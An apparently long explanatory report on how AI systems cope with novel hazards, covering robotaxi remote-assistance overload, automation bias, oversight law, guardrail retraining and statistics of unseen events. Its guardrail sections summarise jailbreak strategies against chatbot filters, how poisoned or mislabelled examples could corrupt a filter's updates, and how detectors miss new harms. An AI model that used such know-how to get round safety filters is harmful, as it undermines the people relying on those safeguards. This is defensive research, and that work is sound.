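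After ten minutes, staff have answered 50 requests and 450 cars are still waiting. A car that joins the queue now will wait 90 minutes. With ten staff instead of five, the wait would still be 40 minutes. If the software asked for confirmation one tenth as often, requests would arrive at five a minute, about as fast as five people could answer them.

Staffing plans based on normal days assume that cars need help independently of one another. That assumption fails in novel events because one event, such as a power cut or a flood, can affect a whole city, and because cars that run the same software tend to become uncertain about the same things. Similarly, COVID-19 raised the number of sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals within weeks.

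The stopped cars also made the situation harder to resolve. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car as a separate case. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed a failure of that kind.

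Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the March hearing it had set up a way to prioritise urgent problems. The software change should reduce requests in the next power cut, but it won't help with other kinds of event, for which the cars would again have no context. A more general remedy would be for staff to recognise when hundreds of requests share a cause and answer them together, although a wrong answer would then affect hundreds of cars.

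### Judgement when nobody has seen it before

Sometimes a person with little time and no precedent makes the right decision. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

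Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust a system that had only recently entered service, and ground radar showed nothing. He was also an engineer who knew how the system worked, and he thought officers with purely military training might have reported an attack. Even so, he recalled putting the odds that the attack was real at about 50-50.

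Petrov was in a better position than the operator in Tempe because he was paying attention, had minutes instead of seconds, and had a second source of information, as the staff dealing with the Thule alarm did in 1960. But one famous success doesn't show how often people get such decisions right. His main reason for doubting the alarm was that it didn't look like the attack he expected. A novel hazard won't match people's expectations either, so the same reasoning could lead someone to dismiss a real one.

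In experiments, people often accept a system's output even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to mention certain events, the students responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% of the same events without an aid. When the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments showed to be wrong, the students followed it 65% of the time.

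Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
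| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These people were looking directly at the evidence and had no emergency to deal with. The results are especially concerning for novel risks, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when an input is unfamiliar, and the person checking it may have no experience of their own to judge the output by.

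Too many alarms produce the opposite error. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, often reasonably, because many of the alerts were unhelpful. But in 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept one. If that effect compounds, five extra reminders would reduce acceptance to about 17% of its original level.

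A detector of novel hazards is likely to cause this second problem, since nearly all of its alarms will be false when real hazards are rare. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alarms, but staff may then assume they are safe whenever no alarm sounds. Designers can reduce both errors by giving people other evidence to check, such as the ground radar data Petrov had.

### Learners that ask for help

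*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) is a theoretical study of whether a system can decide for itself when to call on a person and still come with a guarantee. The learner faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Any mistake might be irreparable, so the learner can't experiment to find out what works.

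If *mₜ* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, the chance of avoiding it over all *T* steps is the product

*m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T*

The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step, so small risks lower it much more than they would lower an average. A risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps. The learner's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own, and the aim is for regret to approach zero while the learner asks questions less and less often.

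Plaut and colleagues first proved that this is impossible in general. They divided the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that learning the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 30,000 sections and two possible actions. The wrong action carries a 1 in 60,000 risk of catastrophe in the middle of a section, falling to zero at the edges. A learner that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the rest. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

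The researchers then showed that success is possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules for how to act, asks the mentor some questions at random, and gives less weight to rules that disagree with the answers. Before it acts on a rule, it finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too different from the present one, it asks for help. This check uses a novelty score with a threshold, like the detectors described earlier.

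The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the similarity check limits how much each one can cost. The second limit depends on an assumption called local generalisation:

*|risk of the mentor's action here − risk of using the mentor's action from a similar situation| ≤ L × distance between the situations*

where *L* is a constant that the learner doesn't need to know. In other words, what was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

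When *n* measurements describe a situation and the learner takes *T* steps, regret shrinks at least as fast as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the number of questions grows no faster than *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions with one measurement, and a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions with ten. These are upper bounds, so a learner may do better in practice, but they guarantee little for camera images, which contain millions of measurements.

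Local generalisation is also the assumption most likely to fail when a risk is novel. The pickup truck towed backwards in Phoenix is an example. Plaut and colleagues point out that the assumption only has to hold for some way of describing situations, and that a detector's novelty score could measure the distance between them. But the score may not measure that distance well, as with the network that gave dogs and cats nearly the same features.

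The proof assumes a mentor who answers every question immediately and never changes policy. Waymo's staff could not answer every question immediately during the power cut. The guarantee also compares the learner with the mentor, so it is of little use if the mentor doesn't understand the situation either. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such a system at all where there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

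A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to settings where actions permanently change what happens next. It proves that a learner can eventually perform nearly as well on average as it should while asking fewer and fewer questions. This result also relies on a mentor and on transferring knowledge between similar states.

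### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and disregard or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. There may be no safe state for a vehicle on a railway crossing, or for a system whose alerts a hospital depends on.

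Article 14 of the EU AI Act says overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but the evidence that awareness is enough is weak. In a follow-up experiment published by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, people trained specifically about automation bias became less likely to follow wrong recommendations but were no better at noticing events the computer had missed. Failing to notice such events is the error that matters most when a system does not recognise a new hazard.

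In the same experiment, two people working together made as many of these errors as one person alone. Article 14 requires at least two people to separately confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. Separate checks should work better than a joint one because one person's mistake is less likely to influence the other person. But both may still make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading output.

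The article does not specify how many overseers a system needs or how quickly they must respond. It requires only that oversight be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A company could therefore equip and train its staff well and still have far too few people on a day when every unit needs help. The article mostly does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to vehicle-safety law.

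These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their developers change the design significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

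## Adding a new risk category after it has been found

After people have dealt with a new hazard, the system will still fail in the same way next time unless its developers change it. For most content filters, this means retraining the model on labelled examples of the new harm. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a guardrail that screens conversations with its customers' chatbots. Its staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to add each new threat. Sangfor has automated most of this work since April 2026, and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes the process. Two of the paper's eight authors work for Sangfor and the lead author was an intern there, so its results come largely from people with an interest in the product.

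### Noticing a category that has no name

Most new categories, such as help with gambling, come to Sangfor's attention through its customers. Sangfor also runs an automatic search for categories that nobody has reported. A language model converts each conversation *x* into a vector *φ(x)*, such that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The novelty score is the mean cosine distance to the 10 nearest training examples, *x₁* to *x₁₀*:

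*s(x) = (1/10) Σᵢ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(xᵢ)))*

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the average cosine between a conversation and its ten nearest neighbours is 0.9, the conversation's score is 0.1, and if the average is 0.6, the score is 0.4.

To set the threshold, Sangfor scores every training example against the others and takes the 99th percentile of the scores. Software groups the live conversations above that threshold by similarity and sends a group to staff only when it contains at least 30 conversations. Staff decide whether the group represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users talk about, or noise. Sangfor recalculates the threshold from the enlarged training set after each update, so a category the guardrail has learned no longer counts as novel.

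### From 30 examples to 4,000

Once staff confirm a new category, they write a description of it and attach at least 30 real examples. The description must define the category's boundary. For gambling, coaching someone to bet or cheat is harmful, but discussing gambling for regulatory purposes or discouraging it is not, even if the words are the same.

Several large language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones are deliberately close to the boundary between the two, such as a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. If the harmless examples were on unrelated subjects, the guardrail could classify the examples correctly by blocking every mention of gambling.

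Another model checks the labels against the staff's description and sends faulty examples back. The current guardrail then classifies each remaining example eight times. Sangfor keeps every example that the guardrail got wrong at least once or classified with an average confidence of 0.8 or less, along with a sample of the easier ones. For gambling, this left 2,740 examples.

The easy examples matter because the hard ones were mostly harmful gambling requests that the old guardrail had missed. When the researchers trained on the hard examples alone, the new version wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless messages, compared with 1.5% when they included the easy ones.

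### Retraining and release

Sangfor trains each version from the same base model on all the examples it has kept. It calculates F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed harms and false alarms. A version is ready for release if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the language models write new examples. In all other cases, the version gets an extra round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts. After two failures, staff take over.

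A typical update takes 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and describe it, 5 to write the examples, 3 to check them and 6 to train. The extra round adds about 8 hours.

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor needed to add 15 threats, and the automated process handled 14 of them. The process failed twice on the other, which used a language the example-writing models were weak in, so that threat went back to staff. Before automation, staff could add only three or four threats a month.

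The paper gives detailed results for six threats. Three were new ways of disguising familiar harms, and three were new categories of harm:

| New category | F1 of the original guardrail | F1 after the category's own update | F1 after all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about which country a territory belongs to | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous advice presented as safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
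| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 |

For gambling, the guardrail caught 99% of harmful messages, up from 43%, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, down from 18%.

The starting scores are low partly because Sangfor built the tests from harmful messages that its guardrail had let through and harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged. The later scores are more informative because the tests used real messages that Sangfor had kept out of training. The researchers also repeated all six updates on three other base models and got similar results.

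Eight guardrails from other developers also did badly on false territorial claims, with F1 scores between 0 and 27. But Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the country where it operates, and other developers may never have intended to block such claims. A filter that reads a written policy might have done better if its policy had included a rule against them.

### An alarm that depends on odd wording

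The researchers compared Sangfor's process with a system that starts its own updates. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a small guardrail that calculates the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt's features to those of familiar safe and unsafe prompts. If the distance is too large, it treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and trains on it. In their own test, which used ten ways of disguising harmful requests, the guardrail detected 95.5% of the disguised prompts. It then needed a median of two training steps to reach its best performance on each type of disguise.

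In Sangfor's tests, AdaptiveGuard did not flag false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice as new risks, so it never trained on either. Its F1 score was 18.80 on the false claims and 70.05 on the dangerous advice. The developers had trained it to separate ordinary prompts from disguised ones, which have unusual wording or formatting. A false statement about a city is worded and formatted like a true one, so a detector has to use the statement's meaning to identify it as a new kind of harm. AdaptiveGuard's training did little to encourage it to learn features for that.

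AdaptiveGuard did flag examples of the other four threats, including gambling, but only 20% to 60% of them. The researchers trained it on all the examples, including those it had missed, and its final scores were still lower than Sangfor's.

This is good evidence that a detector of odd wording can miss new harms, but it doesn't show that Sangfor's novelty score would have found them. Sangfor's process started with a category that staff had already confirmed, while AdaptiveGuard had to detect a new category first. The paper does not report how many new categories the novelty score has found or missed.

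The score may well have trouble with dangerous safety advice. One harmful message in the tests tells people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. A harmless one tells them to open the windows and leave. Both give advice on gas leaks, so their vectors are probably close together. If the training data contained good advice on gas leaks, the bad advice might not look new.

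### Harms that are rare or already under way

The minimum group size of 30 keeps staff from having to review every odd message, but it also delays or prevents the discovery of rare harms. For example, if a service handled a million conversations a month and one in 200,000 involved a new harm, there would be five cases a month. Collecting 30 would take six months, even if every case scored above the threshold and the software put them all in the same group. In that time, about 60,000 ordinary conversations would also exceed a threshold set at the 99th percentile.

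With a smaller minimum group size, the system would find rare harms sooner but send staff more meaningless groups. Any fixed minimum also ignores severity. Five requests about a serious new danger may deserve more attention than 500 about a minor one, but the novelty score measures only distance from the training data. If a customer complains, staff can look for more examples themselves, even when the group is below the minimum.

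The published times also leave out the period before staff know about a threat. If a new harm occurs ten times a day, collecting 30 cases takes three days, and about seven more get through during a 16-hour update. The 16 hours do not include the review before release. Staff mostly learn of new categories after the guardrail has let harmful cases through, but Sangfor can sometimes start earlier on new ways of disguising familiar harms, because its staff also study published research and attack their own system.

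### Forgetting old categories

Training a model on new examples can make it lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a significant obstacle for systems that must keep adapting. The usual remedies are to limit how much training can change the model and to mix old examples in with the new ones.

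Sangfor's method of retraining on everything seems to work so far. After six updates, the guardrail's F1 on each of the first five threats was within 0.6 points of its score when Sangfor first added that threat. Its average on six general safety tests rose from 85.3 to 86.8. Its score on one of those tests fell by 4 points when Sangfor added gambling, but recovered in the next update.

The release rule gives weaker protection than these results suggest. It compares each version only with the previous one, so a guardrail that lost 4 points on an old threat in each of five updates would pass every time and end up 20 points worse. The rule also can't detect losses on harms Sangfor doesn't test for.

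*UniGuard* provides more evidence that forgetting is avoidable. It retrained a small guardrail on 1,000 cases rewritten in several formats, such as conversations and records of AI agents' actions. The guardrail's average F1 on older kinds of test fell by only 0.35 points. However, those cases contained familiar harms in new formats, and a new category might cause more forgetting.

Yang and colleagues found a difference between two ways of updating AdaptiveGuard. When they adjusted a small set of added parameters, its median F1 on ordinary prompts was 85.2. When they retrained the whole model, it was 80.0. Both versions blocked essentially all the new attacks, so retraining the whole model appears to cost only 5 points. But the ordinary prompts consisted of 640 harmful and 314 harmless ones, and a filter that blocked every prompt would have scored

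*F1 = 100 × 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 80.3*

The fully retrained model may therefore have learned to block almost everything. The updates contained only harmful prompts, so nothing in them would have discouraged this. Sangfor avoids the problem by including as many harmless examples as harmful ones.

### Learning from false examples

An updating process can also learn the wrong thing if someone feeds it misleading examples, which is known as poisoning. Sangfor's researchers say that human confirmation keeps the evidence clean and makes the process hard to poison. This is plausible, since an attacker would have to mislead the staff as well as the software, but the researchers report no test of it.

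Human confirmation also creates a single point of failure, because the language models write examples from the staff's description and the checking model judges them against the same description. If staff draw the category's boundary in the wrong place, the models will write thousands of examples that repeat the mistake and pass every check. The release test may not reveal the mistake if the people who label its examples share the misunderstanding.

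Without human confirmation, a system can corrupt its own training data even when nobody is trying to poison it. AdaptiveGuard's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. Its test contained slightly more disguised prompts than ordinary ones, so nearly all its alarms were real. If only one prompt in 1,000 were disguised, there would be about 36 false alarms for every real one. A live system that treated every flagged prompt as an attack would then train mostly on harmless prompts labeled as attacks. Yang and colleagues used only correctly detected attacks for the updates, so they did not test this.

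Better software can't fully replace the person who confirms the labels, because a harmless change in familiar inputs can look exactly like something new. Balachandran proved this for detectors in general.

### Training from a single example

A faster process could start before staff have 30 examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a filter could learn from one example of each of six known strategies for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. The researchers gave a language model one successful attack of each kind, and it wrote 1,000 variations per strategy, applying the strategy to different harmful requests. They then retrained the filter on these variations together with harmless messages.

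After the guardrail was trained on the attack strategies, attacks using them succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Attacks using altered versions of the strategies, which it had not been trained on, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The guardrail's threshold was set so that it would block no more harmless messages than before. A simpler defence, which searched for telltale text patterns, also did well against the original strategies, but its effectiveness dropped much more than the guardrail's against the altered ones.

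Writing more variations improved the retrained guardrail far more than using a more capable model to write them. This suggests that most of the benefit came from training the guardrail on each strategy in many settings, so that it learned to recognise the strategy rather than a single request.

One example is probably not enough for a new category of harm. All six strategies disguised requests that were already known to be harmful, so the language model only had to copy the disguise. A single message about gambling does not show whether the rule should cover poker tips, lottery results or a novel about a casino. Someone has to decide what the rule covers, as Sangfor's staff do when they write the description.

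Peng and colleagues also assumed that a slower check could identify harmful answers after the chatbot gave them. This is reasonable for familiar harms, but a checker that has never been told about a new category might miss it too.

### Discovering new classes automatically

Some researchers want the system to find and define new classes by itself. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)* sets this out as a test. The classifier starts with *K* known classes and one class for everything unknown. When it can consistently tell that certain unknown inputs belong together, it adds them as a discovered class. With *D* discovered classes, it then has to sort inputs into

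*K + D + 1 classes*

A wildlife camera that recognises 10 species might start with 11 classes, one for each species and one for unknown animals. If it then separates two new species from the other unknown animals, it has 13. The software for the test supports this procedure, but DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded it, did not use the procedure in its evaluation.

New inputs are easier to group when the model's existing features separate them from everything else. Holder and colleagues describe a method for cases where the features don't separate them and the model has confidently given them a familiar label. The method picks out suspect inputs, looks for additional features that distinguish them, and then trains a new model. This could help with a network like the one that gave dogs and cats almost the same features, where more examples of dogs would be of little use unless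 the features also changed.

Wildlife camera pictures can contain other kinds of novelty besides new species. Existing systems often handle only one kind. For example, a system trained only to detect unusual objects may have trouble when the lighting or viewing angle changes. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) therefore built a test from Serengeti camera pictures that contains several kinds of novelty. Tematelewo's system detects a novelty, identifies its kind, and chooses a response to suit it.

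Even a perfect system for discovering classes would only find groups of similar inputs. It could not determine whether those groups were harmful, which for content filters is a decision about what to forbid.

### Measuring adaptation in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

Sangfor's guardrail stays the same between updates, whereas DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, from 2019 to 2023, studied systems that had to adapt while running. According to Holder and colleagues, some of whom took part, the programme separated the ten teams that built the systems from the six that designed the tests, so that the builders could not prepare for particular changes. The tests included Monopoly, Angry Birds and image recognition.

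Each trial started with normal tasks, and the testers later changed the rules or the surroundings without warning. A detection counted as correct only if the system reported a change after it happened and had raised no false alarm before then. The testers also recorded how many tasks the system needed to notice the change.

They measured adaptation by comparing the system with a good baseline that made no attempt to handle novelty:

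*reaction performance = system's score after the change / baseline's score before it*

*task improvement = system's score after the change / (system's score + baseline's score after the change)*

If the baseline won 80% of games before the change and 30% after, and the system won 60% after, reaction performance would be 0.75 and task improvement 0.67. A task improvement of 0.5 would mean the system did as well as the baseline. The testers calculated both measures over all the games after the change, and again over the first tenth of them. For task improvement, they also used the last tenth, to separate quick recovery from eventual recovery.

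*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents a Monopoly player that was the best on most measures in an independent evaluation. It correctly detected between 32% and 90% of changes, depending on the type. Before any change, it won 76% of games against three opponents. When testers introduced the hardest new kinds of object or action, it won 29%, not much more than the 25% expected if all four players were equally good.

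When the testers made difficult changes to the layout of the board, the player detected only 32% of them but won 82% of its games. It could respond to many changes without recognising them as new because it based its decisions on the current state of the board. Holder and colleagues also conclude from the whole programme that detection and adaptation did not always occur together, and that identifying the type of novelty did not significantly help systems adapt to it.

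*NovPhy* (2023) found that people were much better than programs at noticing changes in a version of Angry Birds. People correctly detected 90% to 100% of changes, depending on the type, usually on the first altered task. The program with the highest overall detection rate detected 27% to 65% and needed 3 to 12 tasks on average. Seven other programs were told when a change had occurred, but they passed none of the later tasks when the change affected the relations between objects, while people passed 97% of the last two of those tasks.

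Current AI agents are far more capable, but they still fail more often when something changes without notice. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on computer tasks, then changed something that a successful solution had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The goal stayed the same and the task was still possible. Across three sets of tasks, the average success rate fell by 16.5 to 30.7 percentage points. On one set, GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%.

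The agents often saw evidence of the change but did not work out what it meant. Telling them what had changed, without saying how to deal with it, recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. Training on thousands of altered tasks also helped with new altered tasks.

When a command fails, these agents get an error message and can try something else. A content filter that lets through a harmful message gets no such signal, so it can't begin to adapt until someone reports the mistake. Holder and colleagues similarly distinguish between systems that learn from the results of their actions and those that only classify what they receive, which need someone to supply labels.

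## Estimating how many hazards remain unseen

When developers add a new category to a system, they still don't know how many more will follow. Their records show how often new kinds of event have appeared. Statisticians can use this to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind, even though the records can't describe a hazard that has never occurred.

### The chance that the next event is new

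*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a sample and wants to know the chance that the next ball has a colour missing from it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the standard estimate of this chance while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

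The same question applies to incident reports. Suppose a developer has *n* reports and is waiting for the next one. If all *n* + 1 reports were in one pile, the latest would be of a new kind only if no other report in the pile matched it. When reports arrive independently from a source that doesn't change, the latest is no more likely to be unmatched than any other. Its chance of being new is therefore the expected share of unmatched reports in the pile. The developer doesn't have the last report yet, but one report hardly changes the share, so

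*chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events*

If 40 kinds of incident appear only once in *n* = 1,000 reports, the chance that the next report describes a kind not yet seen is about 4%. On average, this estimate is too high by at most 1/*n*, or 0.1 percentage points here. Any single estimate can be further off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that the mean squared error is at most about 0.62/*n*, whatever the mix of kinds. For 1,000 reports, this means a typical error of no more than 2.5 percentage points.

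The 4% is the combined chance of all the kinds of hazard not yet seen. It might consist of 40 kinds that each make up one in 1,000 incidents, or of 40,000 kinds that each make up one in a million. Another 1,000 reports would cut the unseen share to about 1.5% in the first case and leave it almost unchanged in the second.

### When an event has never happened

A different calculation applies when developers can define the event in advance and it has not occurred. If the event has a chance *r* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

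*(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n*

If none of a developer's 1,000 incident reports involves a fire, the developer can be 95% confident that fires make up no more than about 0.3% of incidents. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no fires in 1,000 reports.

The harmful outcome being counted can be defined as broadly as "someone dies", which includes deaths from causes nobody has imagined. A long enough record without deaths therefore puts an upper bound on the estimated risk from known and novel hazards combined, which is one reason developers of driverless cars count their miles.

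### Test miles for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to compare their safety with that of human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence.

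| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 11 billion miles in the last row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and requires an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock were writing, so they concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving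 before release.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, says it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the company had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this includes miles with a human supervisor.

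Waymo has therefore reached the smallest of RAND's mileages for deaths, but it is still far from the ones in the billions. The smallest figure applies only if nobody has died, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether anyone has died.

The blog Driverless Future objected that RAND's method counts deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes would raise RAND's figure from 275 million miles to about 300 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters most for very safe cars. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles. That can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths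 would need 275 million.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are common enough to count. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 180 instead of 1,020. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, found 81% fewer over about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, but these are rarer, at about three instead of 58.

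### Whether a fleet has met every scenario

Engineers can also ask whether their cars have encountered every kind of driving situation at least once. This is known as the coupon collector's problem, after a collector who buys packets until a set of coupons is complete. In 2019 Florian Hauer, Alexander Pretschner and colleagues applied it to test drives.

Suppose there are *K* equally common scenarios and a car has yet to meet *j* of them. The chance that its next encounter is new is *j*/*K*, so the wait for a new one averages *K*/*j* encounters. Adding up the waits gives

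*average number of encounters = K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)*

If 1,000 scenarios are equally likely, a developer needs 7,485 encounters on average to see every one, including 1,000 to find the last. To be 95% sure of having seen them all, the developer needs about 9,900.

Some real scenarios are much rarer than others. If ten of the 1,000 each turn up once in a million encounters, a fleet will need about 2.9 million encounters on average to meet all ten. The calculation also requires the total number of scenarios, which nobody knows. Engineers can get a total by classifying situations by features they choose, such as road type and the movements of nearby vehicles. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) offers a formal framework for analysing how much of such a classification a test drive has covered. But covering the whole classification would show only that the cars have met every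 situation in it.

### A changing world and linked events

All of these calculations assume that future events will come from the same source as past ones, but for driverless cars, both the roads and the software change. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT says that Waymo's constant updates make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past miles, since a different version of the system drove many of them.

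The places where the cars drive also change. Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets, but in November 2025 the company began taking passengers on freeways in California. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. Six days later the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective changes, but these did not solve the problem. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so a crash record would not include them, however many miles it covered. Developers who also record near misses have a better chance of finding such a hazard before it hurts anyone.

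The calculations also assume that events are independent, but the requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut were not. If 900 of the 1,000 incident reports came from one such event, the record would contain only 101 separate events. With 40 kinds seen once, the estimated chance that the next event is of a new kind would then be about 40%.

### Who decides what counts as a new kind

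The Good-Turing estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds of hazard exist, but someone still has to decide which events are of the same kind. If the developer merged the 40 kinds seen once into eight broader kinds with five reports each, the estimate would fall from 4% to zero, although the hazards would be the same. Treating every report as its own kind would raise the estimate to 100%.

A sensible classification can still group together situations that require different responses. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman compares two scenes that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary sign, and a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if necessary, and drive on. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car must wait until the worker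 turns the sign to "slow". A classification based on objects would put both scenes in the same category, so the second would not be counted as new, and neither would the pickup truck towed backwards in Phoenix.

### How rare events can hold most of the harm

The estimates show how often unseen events occur, but not how severe they are. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably find no grand prize winner, and so would badly underestimate what the lottery pays out.

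In a made-up example, the 4% of incidents that are of unseen kinds include a few that are extremely costly:

| Incidents | Share of all incidents | Average cost | Cost per incident, averaged over all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds already seen | 96% | $1,000 | $960 |
| Unseen kinds, minor | 3.99% | $1,000 | $40 |
| Unseen kinds, severe | 0.01% | $20 million | $2,000 |

The unseen kinds account for 4% of incidents but 68% of the expected cost. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 90% chance of containing no severe ones. In that case, the average cost estimated from it would be $1,000, a third of the true figure.

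Harm is "heavy-tailed" when very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In a common model, the chance that an incident costs more than some large amount falls by a factor of 2 to the power *k* each time that amount doubles. If *k* is greater than 1, the costliest fraction *q* of incidents accounts for this share of the expected cost:

*share of cost = q to the power (1 − 1/k)*

The costliest 0.1% of incidents account for 1% of the expected cost when *k* is 3 and 53% when *k* is 1.1. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 37% chance of including none of these, so it may be of little help in estimating *k*. Estimating losses beyond the worst on record requires other knowledge, such as the physics that helps forecasters predict record-breaking weather.

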